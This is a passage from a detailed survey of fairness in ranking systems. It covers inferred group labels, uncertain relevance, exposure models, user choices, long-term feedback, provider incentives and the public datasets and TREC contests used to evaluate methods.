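Suppose the officer uses a program that guesses sex from first names, and it wrongly labels e as a woman. With a target of one half, LinkedIn's algorithm DetGreedy now fills the first four places with b, d, c and e. The program's labels make that two men and two women, but the same four people would have been interviewed without any rule, and f still gets no interview.

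If the program also mislabels d as a man, the result is b e c f d k l o. The candidates labeled as women get 78% of the average exposure of those labeled as men, the same as in the alternating order. But the actual women get only 60% of the actual men's average exposure, less than the 65% they had in the score order, and d, the best of them, loses her interview.

Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested fair ranking using group labels guessed by real programs. EthCNN, Ethnicolr and NamePrism guess race from names, Genderize guesses gender from names, and DeepFace guesses both from photographs. The researchers checked the name programs against North Carolina's voter records and DeepFace against a set of labelled faces. The programs tended to classify members of minorities as White, and DeepFace tended to classify women as men.

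They then gave the guesses to DetConstSort, the LinkedIn algorithm that meets its minimums for any number of groups. It re-ranked 3,251 chess players, 3,308 startup founders and 1,115 equestrian athletes. These people had stated their own gender, but paid workers assigned their race labels from photographs, so even the "correct" race labels are other people's perceptions.

For the chess players, every set of guesses produced a much less fair list than the correct labels did, and the guesses from EthCNN and Genderize produced a less fair list than the original ranking. A handful of mistakes could decide how a small group fared:

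| List | Mistake | Result after re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Chess players | 17 White and Asian men labelled as Hispanic men, and three Hispanic men labelled as White | Hispanic men rarer near the top than before |
| Founders | All five supposed Hispanic men were White or Asian | Hispanic men still under-represented |
| Founders | Three high-scoring Black men labelled as Asian or White | Two low-scoring Black men moved to very high places |
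| Equestrians | White women labelled as Asian men | Some White women moved up sharply |

The lists remained almost as useful to the user in all of these cases, so an employer who monitored only usefulness would not have noticed a problem. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using guessed labels for re-ranking unless they are extremely accurate. The alternative is to ask people which groups they belong to, with carefully chosen categories, because these determine which groups a rule can help.

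An auditor who only wants to measure fairness needs fewer labels. *Estimation of Fair Ranking Metrics with Incomplete Judgments* (2021) collects correct labels for a sample, taken mostly from the top of the list, and gives more weight to people who had a low chance of being sampled. On average, the estimates equal the values a full set of labels would give.

### Counting probabilities instead of labels

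Much of the damage comes from treating an uncertain guess as a definite label. Suppose the program estimates that b and c each have a 10% chance of being women, d and f 90%, and e 60%. If each person is given the likelier label, b, d, c and e include two women, but their probabilities add up to an expected number of 1.7. Replacing e with f raises the expected number to 2.0.

In *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes*, Mehrotra and Vishnoi (2022) use such sums to limit the expected number of members of each group in every prefix of a list. They look for the most valuable list within those limits. Mehrotra and L. Elisa Celis had earlier studied the same problem for unordered shortlists.

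The maximums need a margin because the actual number of women can differ from the expected number. If every applicant is equally likely to be a man or a woman, the first two places go to people of the same sex half the time, whatever the officer does. As a proportion of the maximum, the margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the prefix length. Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that no method can do much better, so the guarantee is far more useful for a list of 100 than for four interviews.

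They assume that the probabilities are correct and that errors for different people are independent. Both assumptions hold if a site changes some labels at random to protect users' privacy. The second fails if, for instance, a program misreads all names from one country. The model also doesn't cover applicants who misstate their group to gain an advantage.

Three experiments drew 500 items at a time and ranked 25 of them. The table shows how close each method came to equal representation, with a score of 1 being the fairest possible. The ordinary methods, including DetGreedy, used each item's most likely group label.

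| Data | Ordinary fair methods | Shortlist method, then sorted | Noise-aware ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.68 or less | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Image search for occupations | 0.77 or less | 0.70 or less | 0.81 |
| Chess players, by race and gender | 0.61 | 0.53 or less | 0.67 |

In the artificial data, 40% of the minority labels were wrong, compared with 10% of the majority labels. Under strict requirements, the ordinary methods did worse on this data than a ranking with no fairness rule, which scored 0.75. The other two experiments violated the assumption that the probabilities are correct. For example, only 31% of the chess players given a more than 75% chance of being non-White men actually were. The noise-aware method still did best, so it can tolerate fairly inaccurate probabilities.

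Ghosh and colleagues had objected that methods of this kind are fair only on average over many lists, which may be unacceptable when a recruiter searches for candidates once. Mehrotra and Vishnoi's guarantee covers single lists with high probability, but only up to the margin, which is widest for the short lists that matter most in hiring.

### Giving the possibly best candidate a chance

Errors in relevance need a different remedy. One is the rule in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* that ties a candidate's chance of a high place to the probability that they deserve it. Singh and colleagues' simplest method for following this rule is to draw a plausible merit for each candidate and sort by the draws. If the officer thinks that each total has an independent error with a standard deviation of two points, d ranks above c in 36% of draws, and f ranks above e in 24% but above b in less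 than 2%.

The rule uses only the order of the candidates' merits, not the size of the gaps between them. Suppose one candidate certainly has a merit of 1, and another has a 1% chance of a merit of 200 and otherwise has none. The second has twice the expected merit but can come first only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues reply that an employer who wants such candidates should define merit differently, for instance as the chance of an exceptional success.

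The rule can also make recommendations much worse. In another of their examples, a job site recommends one person. It knows one good majority candidate, and it knows that one of the minority candidates is slightly better but not which one. If there are ten minority candidates and the other nine are unsuitable, the rule gives each of the ten a 10% chance of being recommended, so the site recommends an unsuitable person 90% of the time. Singh and colleagues see an advantage in this, because it gives the site a strong reason to learn more about minority candidates. An employer who can't get better information would still get worse recommendations, although the weaker version of the rule limits how much worse.

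In their tests on lists of 40 films, the lottery lowered ranking quality by less than 1%, and by at most 2% under other settings. They also tried it at the 2020 KDD conference, where 461 people used a system that recommended papers. Compared with sorting, the lottery roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. Users looked at almost 11 pages of recommendations on average under both methods. Those who saw the lottery's lists read fewer abstracts (2.7 per person instead of 3.7) but opened about as many papers. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the test was too small to rule out a considerable loss.

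A lottery can't correct an error that affects a whole group. If every woman's total is three quarters of what it should be, the draws will centre on those low totals and women will still rank too low. Singh and colleagues want the officer to include any suspected error of this kind in the distribution of merit, where others can examine and dispute it, but the officer still needs to know how much the totals were marked down. *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023) instead uses the uncertainty in the scores to find a better trade-off between fairness and usefulness.

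### When one group is harder to judge

A lottery that ignores groups also doesn't solve unequal precision. In the earlier example, groups A and B each have 100 members, of whom 50 are suitable. Half of A's members score 0.9 and half score 0.1, while half of B's score 0.6 and half score 0.4.

*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* proposes that every prefix should contain the same fraction of each group's suitable members. The probabilities in a group add up to its expected number of suitable members, here 50 for both, even if the model can't identify them. For each place, the algorithm compares the best remaining candidate from each group and picks the one that keeps the two fractions closer. Since the totals are equal here, one can simply compare the expected numbers found so far:

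| Place | A's lead if the next person is from A | A's lead if the next person is from B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | B |
| 2 | 0.3 | −1.2 | A |
| 3 | 1.2 | −0.3 | B |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.9 | A |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0 | B |

The lead is back at zero after five places, so the pattern B A B A B repeats for the first 80 places. An employer who reads the first 50 files can expect the following:

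| Method | Files from A and B | Suitable people from A | Suitable people from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting by score | 50 and 0 | 45 | 0 | 45 |
| Equal numbers | 25 and 25 | 22.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Lottery over who is suitable | about 25 and 25 | 20.5 | 13 | 33.5 |
| Equal fractions | 20 and 30 | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Random order | 25 and 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 |

The equal-fractions rule finds a fifth fewer suitable people than sorting, but more than the lottery, and it treats suitable members of both groups alike.

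The amount of extra reading can be higher when one group is very hard to judge. In the earlier example of 12,000 university applicants, staff who sort by score fill the 500 places after reading about 560 files, all from the majority. Under equal fractions, they would read about 1,300 files, 840 of them from minority applicants, and give about 84 places to qualified minority applicants instead of none. The university could also use what staff learn about which minority applicants are qualified to train a better model.

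*Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* assumes that the probabilities are calibrated within each group, that reviewers recognise every suitable candidate, and that group membership depends on a single trait. The calibration assumption is stricter than necessary. If the model understates the chances of everyone in B by the same proportion, B's total falls by that proportion too, so the fractions and the order stay the same. But the rule would not correct a model that understates the chances of some members of B more than others.

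In the paper's artificial data with very unequal precision, the gap between the fractions, added up over the whole list, was 1.1 under this rule, compared with 11.1 under proportional representation, 11.8 under the lottery and 15.4 under sorting. The rule also kept the gap near zero on 2018 US census records, where a model estimated who earned more than $50,000 and the researchers checked the result against actual incomes.

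The researchers then used the measure to audit Amazon's product search. Some of the prefixes they examined appeared to favour Amazon's own brands. They don't consider this conclusive, because Amazon's ranking may use information their model lacked, such as star ratings.

### Small changes in predictions

Retraining a model on slightly different data can slightly change its predictions. If c and d are almost tied, a change of a hundredth of a point can move d from third place to second and raise her exposure from 0.50 to 0.63. In *Stability and Multigroup Fairness in Ranking with Uncertain Predictions*, Devic, Korolova and colleagues (2024) call a method stable if small changes in the predictions cause only small changes in each candidate's chance of being ranked in each place.

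They prove that a method that gives a single order for each set of predictions can be stable only if it ignores the predictions. If two sets of predictions lead to different orders, the order must change at some point as one set is gradually turned into the other. At that point, a tiny change in the predictions moves someone's chance of getting a particular place from 0 to 1. This applies to sorting, to quotas such as DetGreedy's and to the equal-fractions rule.

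The lottery of Singh and colleagues is stable. Devic and colleagues adapt it to models that give each candidate a probability of having each label, such as irrelevant, suitable or extremely relevant. Their version draws a label for each candidate independently, sorts candidates by label and breaks ties at random. Devic and colleagues prove that no candidate's chance of any place in the ranking can change by more than the total size of the changes in these probabilities. If a retrained model raises one candidate's chance of being suitable from 60% to 62% and lowers the chance of being irrelevant from 40% to 38%, no candidate's chance of any place changes by more than four percentage points.

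This guarantee is weaker for long lists because the changes add up. If the probabilities for each of 100 candidates shift by a total of one percentage point, the guarantee only limits the resulting change to 100 points, which rules nothing out. Stability also doesn't make the predictions correct, but it does carry some of their good properties over to the ranking. If the predictions treat similar people similarly, those people will also have similar chances of each place. If the predictions are unbiased for each of many overlapping groups, the ranking satisfies a corresponding condition for those groups.

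### Items that draw the eye

The standard attention curve assumes that only position matters. Sarvi, Heuss and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Effect of Outliers in Fair Ranking*, using webcams to record where 40 university students and staff looked. On an ordinary page of smartphones, attention fell from the top down. On a similar page, the third phone had a higher price, coloured tags and more text than the others. People tended to look at that phone first and gave it the most attention, and they gave the phones at the top less attention than on the ordinary page. On a page of research papers, an unusual fourth result also got the most attention, but people's reading order changed less. The study used only one pair of pages for each kind of search, so it shows that conspicuous items can change the curve, but not how much they usually do.

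Suppose c has a badge in the alternating order that draws as much attention as first place, taking half of it from b and half from d. The women's exposure then falls from 78% of the men's to 60%. With the same badge in the score order, it falls from 65% to 53%. The alternating order is still fairer to the women, but the officer would overestimate how much exposure they get.

The error is more serious if the system learns from clicks. According to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation*, such a system will overrate items that get more exposure than it assumes. Suppose 1,000 users all look at a conspicuous item in fourth place, and the half who find it relevant click on it. If the system assumes that only 43% of users looked, it divides the click rate of 50% by 0.43 and estimates the item's relevance at 116%. The item then moves up at the expense of better ones.

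One remedy is to keep conspicuous items away from the top. Sarvi and colleagues do this by adding a penalty for such items to the linear program of Singh and Joachims. They tested their method, OMIT, on two sets of academic searches, treating papers with conspicuous citation counts as outliers. It reduced the average number of outliers in the top ten from 1.26 to 0.21 in the first set and from 1.04 to 0.18 in the second. Ranking quality hardly changed, partly because about 90% of the outliers in the second set were irrelevant to the search. No users saw the new lists, and the fairness figures still relied on the standard curve. In hiring, such a penalty could lower a strong candidate's rank because of an unusual profile.

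*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* avoids this problem with a method called FELIX. A candidate with 50 recommendations stands out among people with five, but not next to someone with 60. The linear program's table of probabilities can usually be split into individual rankings in several ways, and FELIX searches for a split that avoids lists in which somebody stands out. This changes who appears together but still meets the fairness condition. In experiments, FELIX greatly reduced the number of such lists without making the rankings less useful or fair.

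### Errors that weaken a method and errors that reverse it

If a coin toss decided who was labelled a woman, both labelled groups would on average have the same make-up, and a quota would favour neither sex. A quota can work against women when the errors are uneven, for example when the error rate is higher for the minority or when a few high scorers are mislabelled, as with d and e.

Errors in relevance follow a similar pattern. Equal random errors in both groups make a list less useful, but if one group's scores are wrongly lowered, a method that rewards merit can put that group at a disadvantage. This happened with the linear program in the earlier test with a missing feature. A quota can still work if all of a group's scores are lowered by the same amount, but it depends completely on the group labels. An employer with good labels and doubtful scores therefore has more reason to choose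 a quota than one with good scores and guessed labels.

A wrong attention curve mostly changes how much a method achieves, as with c's badge. It is more dangerous when the system also uses the curve to estimate relevance from clicks, because the error then affects who the system treats as deserving.

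## What happens after the list is shown

Candidates who get a fair share of places in a ranking may still not get a fair share of interviews. *Fair ranking*, the 2022 review by Gourab Patro and five colleagues, treats this gap as a central weakness of the field. The reviewers argue that most methods account only for the places in one list, or the total over many lists, and leave out what users do with a list, how one ranking affects the next, and how providers react to the rule. They also criticise the assumption that platforms know relevance, group membership and attention exactly. A platform that reports good fairness figures without checking any of this may be guilty of what they call "fair-washing". One of the six, Meike Zehlike, helped develop FA\*IR and DELTR, two of the methods the criticism applies to.

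### Equal exposure with unequal results

In one of the review's examples, a site ranks six workers for two employers. Workers A, B and C belong to a red group and D, E and F to a blue group. First place gets 0.6 units of attention, second place 0.3 and third place 0.1.

| Employer | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (red) | D (blue) | E (blue) |
| 2 | F (blue) | B (red) | C (red) |

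Each group has a total exposure of 1, so the two lists satisfy the usual exposure rules. But employer 2 is prejudiced against blue workers, ignores F, and treats B and C as if they were first and second. The red group then gets 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5 units of attention, and the blue group gets 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. This gap doesn't show up in exposure figures because a position counts the same regardless of who holds it.

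Timing can have a similar effect. Suppose two news agencies publish equally good articles about the same event. Agency A's article is first at the start and agency B's is first later. If first place gets 0.6 units of attention and second place 0.4, each agency's exposure adds up to 1. But if readers' interest has halved by the time B moves up, A's exposure is worth 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and B's is worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. This is a problem for methods that even out exposure over many rankings. For example, a job applicant gains nothing from reaching first place after the employer has filled the vacancy.

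### How people choose from a fairer list

In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested whether a fairer order changes whom people pick. They paid 1,079 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to act as employers. For each of three tasks (shopping, staffing an event and helping with a move), participants saw ten workers on one page and picked four in order of preference.

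The workers' records came from the freelancing site TaskRabbit and included the number of completed tasks, the share of positive reviews and a reliability figure. The researchers looked for searches in which three of the ten workers were women and most of the women were in the lower half of the list, because otherwise a fairness rule would have little to correct. They found three such sets and gave every worker a new name.

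Each participant saw TaskRabbit's own order, a random order or one produced by DetGreedy, LinkedIn's algorithm. The paper gives women's target share as 42%, their share of workers on TaskRabbit. But it reports an order with women in second, fourth and sixth place, which DetGreedy produces for a target of 58%. The experiment therefore seems to have tested a stronger rule than the researchers intended.

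| Task | Choices counted | TaskRabbit order | Random order | DetGreedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | First only | 10.3% women | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event | First only | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | First only | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Moving | All four | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event | All four | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | All four | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

DetGreedy brought women's share of first choices close to 30%, their share of the workers. The gain was 7 to 17 percentage points for first choices but at most about 5 points over all four choices, so the rule would matter most when an employer hires one person. The random order produced half to two thirds of the gain in first choices. Much of the benefit therefore came from abandoning TaskRabbit's order, and any order that didn't put the women near the bottom would have helped.

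The effect also depended on the women's records. The next table averages the results for all four choices over the three tasks and shows them beside women's share of exposure, calculated from the standard attention curve. Each arrow goes from the value under TaskRabbit's order to the value under DetGreedy's.

| Women's records compared with men's | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of choices |
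|---|---|---|
| Far fewer completed tasks | 23% → 31% | 18% → 22% |
| Better overall | 21% → 31% | 46% → 47% |
| Similar | 20% → 31% | 18% → 24% |

When the records were similar, women's exposure rose by 57% and their share of choices by 38%. When the women had better records, participants already chose them almost half the time, and the extra exposure barely changed that. Exposure therefore roughly predicts choices when candidates look alike, but does so poorly when users have other reasons for choosing.

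One such reason was the participants' ideas about who suits which job. After accounting for records and rank, participants were less likely to choose women for the move than for the event. Sühr and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the same records but every worker's gender swapped, so that three men competed with seven women. Under DetGreedy, the men got 30.9% of the choices for the move, more than the women had received when they were the minority, but the men did worse than the women had in the other two tasks.

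Some participants also applied their own fairness rules. In about 12% of a sample of 100 longer explanations, participants said they had tried to balance men and women. Others admitted to discriminating in one task and making up for it in another. A platform's rule may add little when users are already correcting the list themselves.

The participants weren't hiring anyone for real, and all ten workers fitted on one page. On a site where employers have to scroll, a low rank harms a worker more, so a fairer order could have a larger effect than it had in this study.

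### Small advantages that grow

Exposure today can affect tomorrow's ranking, as on the news site where articles with a few early readers pulled ahead of the rest. Users also tend to choose what others have chosen. *Fair ranking* cites the TaskRabbit experiment as early evidence that constantly rebalancing exposure doesn't stop early leads from growing. But the participants' choices didn't affect later rankings, so the experiment can't settle the question.

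*Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulates a social network that suggests people to connect with, like the "People you may know" lists on large sites. The network has 1,000 members, of whom 65% belong to a majority group that starts with 30% more connections per person. Members with large networks see suggestions more often and accept more of them. All members prefer people who resemble them or already share connections with them.

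After 2,500 steps without a fairness rule, the majority's lead in connections had grown from 30% to 60%. The researchers then reran the simulation with a rule that gave both groups equal average exposure. The majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the members. The gap in connections still widened, although more slowly than without the rule, and an auditor who checked only exposure would have missed this. Minority members ended up with about two more connections on average than they would have had without the rule.

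A stricter rule equalised the expected number of new connections per suggested member. It worked for the suggested members, since 65.4% of those who gained a connection this way belonged to the majority. But viewers also gain a connection when they accept a suggestion, and the rule did not adjust for this. Majority members saw more lists and accepted more suggestions, so they received 68.7% of all new connections, counting both members of each connection, and the gap grew again.

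Akpinar and colleagues also analyse a simpler model, in which equal exposure falls short even though everyone uses suggestions equally. Newcomers join one at a time, and 35% of them belong to the minority. Each newcomer sees one suggestion after another until one leads to a connection. Suppose that a suggestion succeeds with probability 0.7 if both people belong to the same group and 0.3 if they don't. Under equal exposure, 35% of suggestions are minority members, so a minority newcomer connects to another minority member with probability

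0.35 × 0.7 / (0.35 × 0.7 + 0.65 × 0.3) = 56%

and a majority newcomer connects to a minority member with probability

0.35 × 0.3 / (0.35 × 0.3 + 0.65 × 0.7) = 19%.

Out of 100 newcomers, about 32 connect to a minority member, but 35 would have to for the groups to stay level. In the long run, minority members' networks are about 7% smaller than majority members'. Without the equal-exposure rule, they would be about 12% smaller, so the rule removes roughly two fifths of the gap.

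The researchers prove that the gap closes if the site keeps adjusting its suggestions so that every newcomer has a 35% chance of connecting to a minority member. To do this with the same numbers, the site would have to fill 56% of majority newcomers' suggestions with minority members, and 81% of minority newcomers' suggestions with majority members. That works against the preferences of both groups, including minority members who joined to find one another.

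All these results depend on assumptions about how people behave. Akpinar and colleagues point out, for instance, that people with very large networks might stop using suggestions and wait for invitations. The majority's lead would then grow more slowly than in the simulation.

### Attention that moves to other items

Attention can also spill over from one item to another. In an example from *Fair ranking*, an online shop recommends five products equally often, so each gets 20% of the visitors. Each product's page also suggests two similar products, and a fifth of the visitors follow those links. Products b and c are each suggested on four of the five pages and get 24% of the attention each. Products a and d are each suggested on one page and get 18% each, while e is suggested on none and gets 16%. As a result, b gets 50% more attention than e even though the shop's main ranking recommends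 them equally often.

Visitors may also arrive from a search engine, a price-comparison site or social media, whose rankings the shop does not control. The reviewers leave open whether a fair platform should offset inequalities that begin elsewhere or ignore them for the sake of competition.

### Providers who adapt to the rule

A rule that guarantees exposure to every item rewards providers for listing more items. In the review's example, providers A and B each have two relevant items, and a site recommends one item at a time. If each item gets a quarter of the recommendations, each provider gets half. If A then lists a copy of one item and the site doesn't notice, each of the five listings gets a fifth of the recommendations, and A's share rises to 60%. If A had eight listings and B still had two, A would get 80%.

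The site could divide exposure among providers instead of items, but A could then open a second account. The reviewers suggest giving weight to features that are hard to copy, such as a video's views or a product's reviews. That would hold back copies, but also genuine newcomers, who have no views or reviews yet.

People can also gain by withholding information. Some universities let applicants leave out admission-test results, to be fair to those who couldn't take the test. Applicants who took it and did badly can then hide their scores.

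Providers may also respond honestly, as when a restaurant improves its food to rise in a ranking. A fairness rule changes how much exposure the restaurant gains by improving. If the ranking simply sorts restaurants by merit, the restaurant gains exposure only when it passes a competitor. If exposure is proportional to merit, every improvement brings a little more, and if all restaurants get equal exposure, improving brings none. Providers may also drop their specialities and copy whatever ranks well, which leaves users with less variety.

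The reviewers cite research in which providers on content-sharing platforms changed what they produced to suit a ranking algorithm, so providers clearly do respond to rankings. But the duplicate listing is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often anyone exploits a fairness rule in practice.

### Lists where a high place does harm

The methods described so far assume that providers want to be seen, but people on a list of suspected fraudsters do not. Yang and Stoyanovich, for example, ranked criminal defendants from highest to lowest predicted risk of reoffending. If an authority used such a list to decide whom to investigate, a minimum share for a protected group near the top would add to the group's burden, so the group would need a maximum share instead.

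The problem is harder when a site adds up attention over many searches and the attention is harmful in only some of them. Suppose dentists X and Y are equally relevant to two searches, "best dentist" and "worst dentist", and only first place gets attention. If Y comes first in the search for the best and X comes first in the search for the worst, each has one first place, so the result is perfectly fair by an ordinary measure of accumulated exposure.

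*What's in a Query* corrects this by multiplying both attention and relevance by the search's polarity, a number that is positive when being found is good and negative when it is bad. With polarities of +1 and −1, X's attention is −1 and Y's is +1. Each one's relevance adds up to zero because the two searches cancel out. Under the corrected measure, X therefore got too little attention and Y too much.

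However, adding up positive and negative attention can miss another kind of unfairness. If X came first in both searches, X's good and bad attention would cancel out and Y would get none, so both totals would be zero and the result would again look fair. The paper also proposes measures that compare the whole distribution of a person's attention with that of their relevance. These would detect the problem because X's attention is concentrated in two extreme values.

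The researchers tested their method on doctors' ratings, on Wikipedia articles and on artificial data in which women got attention only in negative searches. Every fairness measure they tried changed when they accounted for polarity. Ignoring polarity often made rankings look fairer than they were, especially in comparisons between groups.

Somebody still has to decide which searches are harmful. The researchers labelled the doctor searches by hand, and for the articles they used a program that detects positive or negative wording. Such a program would probably miss a neutrally worded search, such as "applicants for further checks", even though ranking high in it could do real damage.

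### The case for looking at places

A platform decides the order in which candidates appear, but employers decide whom to hire. *Beyond Exposure* similarly distinguishes exposure, which a ranking system controls directly, from income, which it can influence only through exposure. Rankings are also easier to audit than hiring. Anyone with the lists can count the women near the top, while checking who got the job requires records that employers may not share.

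Aiming for equal results can also have unwelcome consequences. In the example with six workers, the site could compensate for employer 2's prejudice by changing both lists:

| Employer | First place | Second place | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D (blue) | E (blue) | A (red) |
| 2 | B (red) | C (red) | F (blue) |

Employer 2 still ignores F, so attention is almost equal, with 1.0 units for the red group and 0.9 for the blue group. But the site achieved this by giving a prejudiced employer the list he or she wanted, and by moving A from first to last for an employer who did not discriminate. Many people would consider the original lists fairer, even though their results were worse for the blue group.

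Place in the ranking still appears to matter. The fairer order in the TaskRabbit experiment helped women in most cases, and equal exposure slowed the growth of inequality in the simulated network. A platform can therefore correct exposure first, provided it also checks the outcomes that follow.

### Aiming at income, needs or retention

Some recent methods try to get closer to what providers want. *Beyond Exposure* defines a provider's income from a place as

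income = exposure × income per unit of exposure

where the second factor can change over time. Its method, DIDRF, aims to make each item's accumulated income proportional to its relevance. For each place in the list, it scores an item by its relevance plus a correction that favours items whose income has fallen behind. The correction takes into account how much the place would earn that item at the moment. In the news example, the method would count B's late turn in first place at half its value and owe B more exposure later.

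The researchers compared DIDRF with earlier fairness methods, which they adapted to the same goal. On a small web-search data set with known relevance, sorting by relevance produced an income unfairness of 24.2. The best earlier method reduced this to 1.3 and DIDRF to 1.2, with a loss of about 12% of ranking quality. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the goal, and the new algorithm added a little more.

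DIDRF needs figures for how much each item would earn from a unit of exposure at any time. In the tests, the researchers took these figures from real advertising campaigns and shop sales, but attached them arbitrarily to unrelated web documents. A real platform would have to estimate them, and errors could send exposure to the wrong providers.

The goal is also open to dispute. If one item earns half as much per view as an equally relevant one, DIDRF has to give it about twice the exposure. That helps a worker whom prejudiced employers pass over, but it equally helps a seller who loses customers by charging too much.

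Providers may also want different things. An established brand may care mainly about sales, while a new one may want people to see its name. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, therefore give each provider its own values for a view and a sale:

gain = exposure × value of a view + sales × value of a sale

Each provider has a target, and a ranking is fair if every provider's gain is the same fraction of their target. The method, EquityRank, moves up items whose providers are furthest behind, while also considering relevance.

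The researchers tested it on recommendations of musical instruments, video games, Alaskan businesses and beers. When they knew all the users and relevance figures in advance, a version of EquityRank was the fairest method on three of the four data sets. On the beer data, a much simpler rule did better. It picked the provider furthest below its target and recommended that provider's most relevant item.

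Tu and colleagues had no access to real providers' needs, so they drew the values and targets at random. Real providers would have to state their own, and under this formula they would have a reason to lie. Suppose half of the people who see an item buy it, and two brands have the same target. The new brand values a view at 100 and a sale at 100, so it gains 150 from each unit of exposure. The established brand values a view at 10 and a sale at 100, so it gains 60. To equalise the gains, the site must give the established brand two and a half times as much exposure as the new one. The new brand gets less exposure because it values views more, unless it understates that value or negotiates a higher target. Tu and colleagues suggest that providers who pay higher promotional fees could expect greater returns, which would let them buy a larger "fair" share.

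A further goal is to keep people from leaving. According to *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a system that maximises immediate engagement can produce lasting disparities and eventually drive away the disadvantaged group. The paper describes a two-level design in which a fast controller orders each list and a slower process sets the controller's exposure target based on long-term effects. This design requires a model of how people will react. The paper concludes that no fairness intervention is beneficial everywhere, because the right choice depends on those reactions.

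### Simulation, assessment and data

The 2022 review's three main proposals were to simulate a ranking's long-term effects in its particular setting, work with the people it affects to assess its impact, and give outside researchers better data.

The most progress has come from simulations, including the work on social networks. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes a simulated employment service that uses a model to decide which jobseekers get extra help. It found that long-term goals conflicted, because decisions that made the groups more equal treated individuals unfairly. Simulations let researchers test a rule without harming anyone, but their results are only as reliable as their assumptions about behaviour. For example, before using the social-network results, a platform would have to check whether its members with large networks accept more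 suggestions.

The reviewers describe an impact assessment that would involve developers, affected communities, outside experts and public agencies, and would follow a system over time instead of judging single decisions. The TaskRabbit experiment observed people's choices, which brought it closer to this than most work, but it covered only one session per person. DIDRF and EquityRank aim to measure what providers gain, but they were tested without real providers.

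Access to data remains the main obstacle to studying these effects. Researchers would need dated records of past rankings, the layout of the page, the other recommendations on it, and how each visitor arrived. Platforms hold this information and have commercial reasons to keep it private.

The reviewers found that official guidance did little to close the gap. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI call for testing throughout a system's life to ensure that it works as intended. A platform that intended only to distribute ranking positions fairly could pass such tests without finding out who got the jobs.

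## What the test datasets can and cannot show

Platforms keep their records private, so researchers usually compare fair-ranking methods on public data collected for another purpose. Zehlike and colleagues found that papers rarely justify their choice of data, except by noting that the data were available and contained a score to sort by. Few papers explain why anyone would rank the people in the data, or whether the data contain the kind of unfairness the method is supposed to correct.

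### What the common datasets contain

| Data | What is ranked | What counts as merit | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 7,214 criminal defendants in Florida | Predicted risk of reoffending | Sex; race (about half are African American) |
| German Credit | 1,000 borrowers | Amount or duration of credit | Sex; age, split at 25 or 35 |
| LSAC | 21,791 American law students | Admission-test score | Sex; race |
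| Chilean admissions | About 650 engineering students in each of five years | University results after the first year | Sex; public or private school |
| XING | The top 40 profiles for each of more than 50 job titles | A formula using education, experience and profile popularity | Sex |
| MovieLens | Films | Viewers' ratings | Chosen by the researcher, such as film companies |
| TREC 2019 and 2020 | Research papers | Clicks | Authors' countries (14% and 18% of authors from developing economies) |
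| TREC 2021 | Wikipedia articles | Assessors' judgements | Continent; sex (19% of biographies are of women) |

Studies that name the same dataset do not always use the same records. Those using COMPAS, for instance, have included anywhere from 4,534 to about 18,000 defendants, so their results may not be comparable.

COMPAS and German Credit come from yes-or-no problems, such as whether a borrower is a good credit risk. They contain no searches, so researchers have to divide the records into lists. If they do this at random, every list resembles the whole population, apart from chance differences. Real searches vary much more. Most candidates may be women in a search for nurses and men in a search for surgeons, and a method that works for one search can fail for the other. The lists can also lack a clear purpose. For example, some rank German borrowers by the amount of credit, largest first,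 which has no obvious use for a lender.

A more serious problem is that the measure of merit is often the same score that the method is trying to correct. Any change to the order then counts as a loss, even if it corrects a bias. For example, if the women's marks are too low, the alternating order corrects a bias but still counts as a loss. FA\*IR's 1.4% loss on COMPAS was measured in this way, using a risk score that may itself be biased. The Chilean data are better in this respect because they include university results from after the admission test, but only for students who enrolled.

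Group labels can also be doubtful. The researchers who collected the XING profiles inferred people's sex from first names and photographs. Vardasbi and colleagues used artificial groups in the Yahoo! web-search data.

Nobody acts on the rankings in these experiments. Sühr and colleagues point out that researchers usually evaluate fair rankings with models of how people click in web search. These models rely on assumptions about how much attention each position gets, and they cannot show whom an employer would choose.

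### The TREC contests

The Fair Ranking Track at TREC was a contest in which several teams ranked the same items for the same searches. In 2019 and 2020, the teams ranked papers for searches that people had typed into Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The organisers did not reveal the groups they would use to measure fairness until the teams had submitted their entries.

The TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track, a contest, counted a paper as relevant if anyone had clicked on it. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) warns that users may prefer well-known authors, which is the bias the contest was meant to counteract. The teams also received only papers that the search engine had already placed near the top, so they could not promote good papers that it had ranked low. An entry that shuffled the papers at random did well on fairness but worst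 on usefulness. The entries' fairness rankings changed when the organisers grouped authors by citation record instead of by their country's level of development.

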